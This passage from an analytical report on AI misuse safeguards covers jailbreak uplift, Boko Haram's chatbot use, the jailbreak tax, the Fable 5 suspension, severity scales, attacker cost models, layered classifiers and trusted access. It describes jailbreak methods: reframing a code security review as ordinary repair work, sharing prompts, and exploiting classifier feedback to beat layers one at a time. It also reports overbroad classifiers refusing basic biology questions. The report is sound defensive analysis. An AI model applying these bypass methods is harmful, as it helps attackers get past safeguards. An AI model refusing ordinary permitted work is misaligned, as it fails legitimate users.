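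Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the invented novices above, a 1.4-fold improvement would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to only 0.14%. Among 1,000 of them, the model would add 0.4 expected successes instead of nine.

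The participants' difficulties support the idea that beginners can't make full use of a model. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which an expert would have been more likely to catch. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

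The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them, whereas a determined attacker could practise for much longer. But the participants also had an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Trial results from beginners may also apply poorly to an armed group with years of experience. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, studied one such group, Boko Haram, in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. Both of the group's main factions had used AI for help with weapons, planning, operational security and reviews of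 past missions.

ADF Magazine reports that the tools included ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, and quotes Juelich's finding that users got round some of the safeguards. The factions had specialised AI units and trained their members to use AI. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

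Some of the gains were in safety and speed of learning. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The Decoder reports that a former commander described using AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles.

These interviews are good evidence that the group used AI, but they don't measure uplift. The group was making bombs long before chatbots existed, and nobody can say how its attacks would have gone without AI. Press accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because models and their safeguards changed a great deal over those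 years.

The study still suggests that a poorly resourced attacker may not be a lone novice. If one member of a group learns a jailbreak, the group's own trainers can teach it to everyone else. Members of looser networks can also share what they learn. DW mentions researchers who saw extremists on the messaging app Telegram trading prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Juelich, quoted by The Decoder, says that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. The group's experience with explosives would be little help in a biology laboratory, where its members might do no better than the trial's participants.

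### How much a jailbroken model can still do

Uplift also depends on whether a jailbreak damages the answers. A model that has to work through a complicated disguise may make more mistakes than one that simply receives the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions in mathematics and biology, since the answers are easy to mark. They made models refuse such questions, jailbroke the models, and compared the results with the original accuracy. If a model originally answers a share *B* of the questions correctly, and gives correct answers in a share *J* of the cases where the jailbreak gets a reply, the jailbreak tax is

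tax = (*B* − *J*)/*B*

If a jailbreak cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The largest loss Nikolić's team found was 92%, in mathematics, but some jailbreaks caused almost no loss. The team tested versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are far less capable than today's best models.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the comparison at Anthropic on newer models, with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of mostly biological questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Better models were better at understanding disguised questions. Accuracy fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on those that only required recalling facts.

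An average over 28 jailbreaks can overstate the loss of accuracy for a skilled attacker, who can choose the best one. The boundary-point search that the UK's AI Security Institute developed reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and 92–100% of the test requests that used it got past Anthropic's classifiers. The other methods that got any requests past the classifiers usually reduced accuracy more, some by about a third. An attacker who can't run an automated search may therefore still have to choose between evading the classifiers and getting good answers.

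Even a small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak can matter in a long project. Suppose a novice needs 30 correct answers, can't tell when one is wrong, and has an independent 7.7% chance each time that the jailbreak spoils the answer. None of the 30 would be spoiled about 9% of the time, or about 55% of the time if the chance were 2%. An attacker with enough training to check the answers and ask again would do much better.

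All five of Zhu's tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show how well a jailbroken model would guide someone through practical work. In a preliminary test with the model working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. But OpenAI found with its strongest jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that a large loss isn't inevitable in agentic work either. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on any such loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

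### Cyber operations and open-weight models

The argument that states gain little is less convincing for cyberattacks. A weapons programme may need to solve a scientific problem only once, but an espionage service has to keep breaking into new networks. Even a state with skilled hackers therefore gains labour and speed from a model, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. If a model let 100 state hackers each run five operations a month instead of one, the state would gain 400 operations a month, while an amateur who went from none to one would gain one a month.

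Amateurs can also gain more from a model in cyberattacks than in biology. A model can write and run the code for an intrusion itself, but it can't do lab work, so an amateur needs much less practical skill for a cyberattack. Cyber safeguards therefore have to deal with substantial uplift for attackers at both ends of RAND's scale.

Open-weight models reduce every attacker's uplift from jailbreaking a commercial model, because they raise *p*₀, the attacker's chance of success without the jailbreak. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, as the essay on hoarding jailbreaks assumed, a jailbroken frontier model could handle tasks about two to three times as long as an open-weight model could. For any particular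 task, this advantage lasts only until open-weight models can do it too.

Lower uplift from a jailbreak doesn't mean less danger, because uplift measures only what one company's safeguards can still prevent. If an open-weight model gives everyone a 5% chance of carrying out some attack, and a jailbroken flagship model gives them 6%, the jailbreak adds only one percentage point. But anyone who had a 1% chance before the open-weight model was available is now much more dangerous, and the flagship's safeguards can't change that.

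### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute about uplift led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model from every customer in June 2026. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

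Anthropic sent the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had helped create several major programmes for reporting software flaws. She describes the paper in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

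On 12 June the US government cited national security authorities in ordering Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's response, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and didn't give specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed a jailbreak had come to its attention. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's access ended at 9:59 that evening.

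The public therefore knows the government's reasoning mostly through Anthropic, but the concern is easy to understand. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same underlying model, and its safeguards keep the public from using that ability. A simple way around them could have given it to anyone with an account.

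Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to the earlier statement that Willison quotes, other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. This matters because a weaker model's abilities raise *p*₀ only if attackers can use them.

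This is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's paper, but weaker evidence about the technique. A problem that every model can solve can't show whether one of them is better than the rest. With the same rewording, Fable might have found flaws in harder code that no other model could find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A direct test would apply it to problems that only Mythos 5 can solve, but the company's public account doesn't describe one.

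Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that the researchers hadn't bypassed anything, because defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at defence, and that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable's abilities within months anyway. According to Techzine, more than 100 security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper when they signed the open letter, so their support is mainly evidence that professionals valued the model.

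On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the reason for the suspension is less clear.

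The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance, including refusals to answer basic biology questions. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the change slows defenders while attackers carry on with other models.

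Her objection is hard to answer if Anthropic was right about the uplift, because blocking help that is freely available elsewhere hinders honest users and provides hardly any protection. The new classifier makes more sense if the technique might have worked on harder problems, but in that case Anthropic's comparison with weaker models didn't settle how much uplift the technique could give.

### A scale for severity

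Governments and developers had no agreed way to decide how serious the Fable bypass was. In July 2026 Anthropic published its draft severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a cybersecurity jailbreak on four parts:

- **Capability gained** is the uplift. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to find the good ones.
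- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and tasks that the technique works on. A method that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

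The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gained is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a standard exercise from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

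The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released the first version of a common framework for grading jailbreaks, according to Kumari's *Explained*. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) described it as a proposal, modelled on the system that security professionals use to rate software flaws.

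The table below scores the Fable bypass and a hypothetical universal biology jailbreak on the four parts, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The scores are illustrative judgements and not official ratings. Both published versions of the scale are for cybersecurity, so applying it to biology extends it beyond that field.

| Part | Fable 5 bypass | Universal biology jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gained** | 0: weaker models gave the same output | 2: modest for novices, probably larger for people with some training |
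| **Breadth** | 1: several flaws, but one kind of task | 3: works on most harmful requests in the domain |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | 2: simple wording, then several manual steps | 2: reusable with little skill, but the laboratory work remains |
| **Discoverability** | 3: easy to find, and now public | 0 while an expert keeps it private, 3 once someone publishes it |
| **Result** | Informational, because the first score is 0 | 7 out of 12, or 10 after publication |

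The result for Fable depends entirely on the first score, capability gained. If the technique had also uncovered flaws that no other model could find, that score would be 3 and the total would be 9. The government and Anthropic could therefore have used this scale in June and still disagreed, but they would at least have known to test whether other models could find the same flaws.

Adding the parts can also give odd results. With the equal weights used here, a jailbreak that scores only 1 for capability gain but 3 on everything else would total 10, the same as the published biology jailbreak, which could help someone start an epidemic. Calculating expected harm avoids this problem by multiplying uplift by *H*, but nobody can estimate either quantity precisely.

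A biology version of Anthropic's draft would probably need a different standard for the capability gained. The draft gives its top score only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. That suits cyberattacks, where skilled teams can use the extra labour. In biology, a jailbreak that made thousands of novices competent but was useless to experts could be more dangerous than one that earned the top score.

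## Matching the defence to the attacker

A severity scale helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but not how hard jailbreaks should be to find. That depends on how much money and effort attackers are able and willing to spend. A defence deters an attacker when the money and effort needed to find, replace and hide jailbreaks outweigh what the attacker would gain over using the best alternative.

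For a campaign of *T* days, let *F* be the cost of finding a jailbreak, *L* the number of days it works, and *S* the cost of hiding, including replacement accounts. If the attacker gains *G* by using the guarded model and *A* by using the best alternative, the defence deters when

*F* × *T*/*L* + *S* > *G* − *A*

The number of jailbreaks, *T*/*L*, must be at least one. An attacker whose resources are less than the left-hand side also has to give up, however large the gain.

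Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 and works for 10 days, and hiding costs nothing. A 100-day campaign needs ten jailbreaks and costs $50,000. That stops a casual user with $500, but not a gang that expects to gain $200,000. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after one day, the campaign needs 100 of them and costs $500,000. The gang would now lose money, but a state with $10 million would spend only 5% of its budget.

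Faster patching alone is unlikely to stop the state. To use up the state's $10 million, the developer would have to either block each jailbreak within 72 minutes or keep the one-day limit and make each jailbreak 20 times as expensive to find.

The $200,000 has to be what the gang gains by using the guarded model instead of the alternative. If the gang could make $170,000 of that with an open-weight model, the guarded model would be worth only $30,000 to it. The ten-day limit would then be enough to keep the gang from using the guarded model, but it would not prevent the crime.

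Attackers can also share a jailbreak. If ten gangs split the $500,000 cost, each pays $50,000 and still makes a profit. But ten users are more likely than one to expose the jailbreak.

### How fast a developer can patch

A jailbreak's life includes the time before the developer notices it. If the developer takes nine days to notice it and one to fix it, cutting the fix to an hour still leaves the attacker about nine days. Attackers who hide well therefore need fewer jailbreaks. In the example, spending $20,000 on concealment that doubled a jailbreak's life to 20 days would reduce the campaign's total cost from $50,000 to $45,000.

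Developers can look for jailbreaks before they see them in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets, and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours. Anthropic's practice is slower. It had a new classifier for the Fable bypass 18 days after the government's order, although it says such adjustments often take one to ten days. It is now setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

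Speed does nothing against someone who needs a single answer, so short projects call for safeguards that make the first success expensive.

### One standard, or several

A developer rarely knows who is typing, so it can't simply match the strength of its defence to each attacker. It can apply the same strong defence to everyone, defend more strongly against more severe harms, or base each user's access on their verified identity.

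The case for one high standard is that attackers can look like anyone, and even a casual user can copy an expert's jailbreak. A strict standard can also bring a model to the public sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses.

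Safeguards also block honest users, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them have called Fable's too broad. A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of all exchanges, but only 1% of exchanges concern biology. If all the mistakes are in biology, the filter blocks 5% of biology exchanges, or two a day for a biologist who asks 40 questions. OpenAI tries to reduce the effect by letting users retry prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol blocks on a less capable model, which helps only if that model is good enough for the task.

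Scaling protection to the severity of the potential harm spares most users this trouble. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for software flaws. It prohibits long automated searches and chained exploits against other people's live systems. The company planned its cyber safeguards around three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

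But the developer may misjudge severity, as the dispute over the Fable bypass showed. A list of catastrophes can also leave out harm that builds up from ordinary help, such as the help Boko Haram got from chatbots in reviewing past missions. Users complain when a developer overrates a danger, but an underrated danger may go unnoticed until after an attack. This is a reason to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with biology.

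Identity checks can separate a security tester from a spy who sends the same words, which neither of the other policies can do. But they exclude honest people who lack the right documents, employer or nationality, and a spy who passes gets more help than an ordinary user.

An invented example shows both problems. Suppose one applicant in 100 is malicious, and a check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones. Then about one in 800 approved users is malicious. That is a large improvement, but a fifth of the honest applicants have lost access, and the calculation leaves out anyone who later steals an approved account.

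A combination seems better than any of these policies alone. A system can apply the same strict standard to everyone who asks for help with mass-casualty weapons, because very few honest people need the answers. Identity checks make more sense for dual-use work, where many honest people need help. For less severe harms, the model's ordinary refusals may be enough.

### When layers share a weakness

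If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But real layers are rarely independent. For example, two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss a disguise that was absent from those examples.

Even a small overlap between the layers' weaknesses can let many more attacks through. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks overall, but 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, about 1.1% get through. That is roughly ten times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently. If 5% of attacks exploit the shared weakness, about 5% get through, and the second and third layers add hardly anything against those attacks. Attackers also look for shared weaknesses, so the proportion of attacks that exploit them is likely to grow.

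Feedback can also weaken layered defences. Suppose three independent layers each let through about one attempt in ten. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the attempt may be able to beat them one at a time and then combine the solutions, which would take about 30 attempts. Such feedback may partly explain why the UK institute's testers, who could see the classifiers' labels, broke GPT-5.6's safeguards so quickly.

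Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the input, the model's reasoning and the output, and compare them to an aeroplane that can land after one engine fails. The comparison holds as long as the checks don't share a weakness that could make them all fail together. OpenAI tries to prevent such shared failures in biology by training GPT-5.6's refusals separately from its classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

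Anthropic's newer classifiers provide some of the best published evidence on layered defences. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first layer of their final design, a probe that needs little compute, sent about 5.5% of real traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from both, giving the probe slightly more weight.

The team tested combinations of probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. A probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, and used less computation. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, probably because the probe and the classifier used different information. The team chose the weights for combining scores on the same data it used for the comparison, which somewhat favours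 the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

The table compares four versions of the system. The computing cost is relative to the separate input and output filters of the previous generation.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.71 | 0.073% |
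| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Final design with a probe | 3.5% | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest result. The first published Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. If the old filters in the table needed about as much computing, the final design adds less than 1%. Its refusal rate of 0.05% includes any harmful requests it caught, so the rate of false refusals must be somewhat lower.

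The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final design. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. At the old filters' rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

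At $200 an hour, the successful tester's 30 hours cost $6,000, while the time all the testers spent to get that one discovery cost about $347,000. If each such vulnerability lasted ten days, a 100-day campaign would need ten of them. That would cost $60,000 for an attacker who could always match the successful tester, and about $3.5 million at the group's average rate. A cost of $60,000 would not deter the gang in the first example if it expected the same $200,000.

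### Barriers along the whole chain

An attacker who gets one dangerous answer usually still has many steps to complete before causing severe harm, so OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards to put barriers at several points along the way.

Some defences act while the model is writing. In Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers read the model's internal signals. If they flag an answer as possibly harmful, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a model that compares the reply with a list of threats. Reviews of whole accounts come later, and the most sensitive capabilities are available only through trusted access.

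In deliberately difficult tests, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The lower cybersecurity rate matters less if an attack takes many steps. OpenAI says that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak.

That is true only if one failure ends the whole attempt. Suppose an attack needs 100 harmful replies and the monitor independently blocks 80.6% of attempts. The chance of getting all 100 without a block is practically zero. But an attacker who can retry each step needs about 5 attempts per reply, or about 515 in total, so the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The chain helps the defender mainly because about 415 of those attempts set off the monitor, which gives the company plenty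 of reason to close the account.

A universal jailbreak removes much of this advantage because the same method works at every step. OpenAI therefore worries less about jailbreaks for single tasks. The universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found in every round of testing are a more serious problem.

A defence with several layers can make a trade-off in one of them easier to accept. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of benign requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it responded safely to slightly fewer of the most severe requests (94.3%, down from 95.8%). The monitor, as another layer, may catch many of the extra failures, unless it tends to miss the same requests.

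For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the combination of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and worked further on the model's own resistance. OpenAI says the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol extends to longer tasks.

### Trusted access in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser safeguards to selected users. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, can use Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.

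OpenAI and Anthropic have differed in how many people they admit. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI planned to give thousands of verified defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to 11 organisations. Other reports put the number of organisations at about 40. A small group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who maintain software or defend a hospital's network.

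OpenAI's programme began as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two newer tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists. The table compares them with the other schemes.

| Scheme | Who can get in | What it unlocks | Checks and monitoring |
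|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Glasswing** | A small number of trusted partners | Claude Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity | Anthropic's redeployment announcement gives no details |
| **Daybreak Blue** | Approved individuals and organisations with authorised defensive work | GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber filters | Identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations |
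| **Daybreak Red** | Approved users whose work includes advanced vulnerability research or exploit development | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has special training and refuses less | The same as for Blue |
| **Trusted Access for Biology Research** | Vetted organisations | Higher-risk dual-use biology from OpenAI's main models | Checks on the institution and the planned use, then monitoring |
| **GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features** | A small group of testers at first | Capabilities that the public version withholds | Press reports give few details |

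OpenAI measured how often each version answers advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The difference is small because Blue removes only the outer filters, and the model itself still refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

This is a great improvement for specialists who had been constantly refused, but it also makes vetting much more important. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts browser cookies, which would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. The protection therefore depends on how well the access programme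 works.

Since September, individual Daybreak accounts have required hardware security keys, physical devices the user must have to log in. The keys make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little to stop an approved user from lending out access. Legal attestations are limited too, since they may deter a consultant who could lose a career but would hardly deter an intelligence officer whose own country won't prosecute.

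OpenAI also advises customers to specify which systems a cyber agent may access and to enforce those limits in software. This could be more useful than another identity check, because a spy with a stolen account would have to change the permitted targets before attacking anyone else. The developer or the customer could require a second person to approve that change.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards on the public version of Astra may flag legitimate work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says this version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but won't create exploits, and that Daybreak users will eventually get more than this version offers.

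Governments can also exclude organisations from access. After Mythos 5 was suspended, American organisations regained access first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. OpenAI says it is also restricting access in high-risk jurisdictions. A hospital in one of these jurisdictions may face the same attackers as one in Ohio but have weaker tools to defend itself.

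### How a developer could argue that its safeguards suffice

To show that its safeguards are good enough, a developer first has to say what they are for. The AI Security Institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful answers, some keep attackers off the system, and some keep the others working over time.
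3. Document the evidence, such as results from red teams, and have outsiders gather or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

Clymer's team, which includes researchers from the institute, turned these steps into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. In their hypothetical example, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester obtains over time. The developer lets testers continue when they would have been banned, so that the search isn't interrupted, and adds the time an attacker would need to replace the account, estimated from a separate test.

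The added time goes into what the authors call an uplift model. Let *p*₀(*t*) be the chance that an attacker who works for time *t* succeeds without AI, *p*₁(*t*) the chance with an unsafeguarded model, and *p*₂(*t*) the chance with the safeguards in place. If the work done in time *t* requires an extra time *E* to evade the safeguards, then

*p*₂(*t* + *E*) = *p*₁(*t*)

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unsafeguarded model, only later. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* from each success, the harm that the safeguarded model adds each year is

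uplift = *a* × *D* × (average *p*₂ − average *p*₀)

where the averages are over the time that different attackers are willing to spend.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each lasting 12 weeks, and each success does $100 million of damage. The chance of success is 0.5% without AI and 4% after 12 weeks with an unsafeguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes six of the 12 weeks, the attacker makes only as much progress as they would in six weeks with an unsafeguarded model, and the chance of success is 1%. The expected harm is $5 million a year without AI, $40 million with the unsafeguarded model and $10 million with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded model therefore adds $5 million a year to the expected harm without AI.

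A developer's response time can affect whether it can release a model. Suppose that twice a year someone publishes a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless until the developer repairs them. If each repair takes a month, the model adds harm at the unsafeguarded rate of $35 million a year for two months and at $5 million a year for the other ten, for a total of $10 million. If each repair takes two months, the total is $15 million. A developer with a threshold of $12 million could release the model in the first case but not in the second.

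This calculation assumes that the risk jumps as soon as the jailbreak appears. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had to complete their projects, so a one-month response was fast enough. The developer in their example would restrict access to the model if it could not fix the jailbreak.

Only some of the inputs come from measurement:

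| Input | Where it comes from | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, extended by extrapolation | Mostly measurement, if the testers resemble attackers |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, plus judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use | Part measurement, part guess |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded model | Capability tests and expert opinion | Mostly judgement |
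| Chance of success without AI | Expert opinion | A guess |
| Number of attempts, and how long attackers persist | Expert opinion | A guess |
| Damage from a success | Expert opinion | A guess |
| Response time | The developer's policy and past repairs | Testable in drills |

The estimate depends heavily on the guesses behind it. In the example, assuming 20 attempts a year instead of 10 doubles the harm. A developer can choose cautious values, but these are multiplied together, so doubling the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success makes the estimate eight times as high. Clymer's team warns that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

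Comparisons are more reliable than the totals. In the example, working safeguards remove $30 million of the $35 million that an unsafeguarded model would add, or 86%. That percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage, since both cancel out. So if a new jailbreak halves the time needed to evade the safeguards, the developer can tell that protection has got worse without knowing how many attackers there are.

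The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a single route to harm. That budget limit is three times what RAND allows an OC2 professional, but novices lack the professional's expertise. The argument excludes gangs, states and insiders. It also excludes attackers who need only a few answers, because the developer couldn't respond in time. Clymer's team leaves that problem open.

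Some of its assumptions could also fail together. The model treats attempts as independent, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A famous jailbreak might attract new attackers just when the safeguards stop working. In the example, tripling the attempts during those two months would raise the year's total from $10 million to about $22 million.

Outsiders can't yet check most real arguments of this kind. OpenAI used an internal report to help decide that GPT-5.6's safeguards were sufficient, and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. The institute suggests sharing the full justification with outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. The reviewers could then question the guesses, which the company has an incentive to make favourable.

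### Which defences work against which attackers

The table gives rough judgements for a hosted model with strong safeguards. "Works" means the defence would usually stop the attacker, and "delays" means it mainly adds time or cost. "Evidence missing" means public evidence doesn't support either judgement. None of these defences applies to an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer.

| Attacker | Refusals and classifiers | Fast patching | Bans and monitoring across accounts | Identity checks for trusted access | Internal controls |
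|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual user** | Works until someone publishes a jailbreak | Works against published jailbreaks, but too late for a single answer | Delays, since a free account takes minutes to replace | Works, because a casual user is unlikely to pass | Not relevant |
| **Automated attack system** | Works against most fixed attacks, but delays adaptive ones | Delays, because the search can start again | Evidence missing on how well providers link accounts | Works unless the operator has a stolen account | Not relevant |
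| **Professional social engineer** | Delays, since a good pretext resembles honest work | Delays, because blocking an ordinary story also blocks honest users | Evidence missing for short, quiet projects | Evidence missing on how often false applicants pass | Delays attempts to get hired or to deceive staff |
| **State-sponsored group** | Delays, probably by hours or days for experts | Delays, by raising costs that a state can afford | Delays noisy groups; evidence missing for quiet ones | Evidence missing on stolen accounts and recruited users | Evidence missing for patient infiltration |
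| **Insider** | Fails if the insider has an unsafeguarded model | Not relevant without a jailbreak | Works best on long projects, if the logs are complete | Fails, because the insider already has access | Works against many lone employees; evidence missing for leaders |
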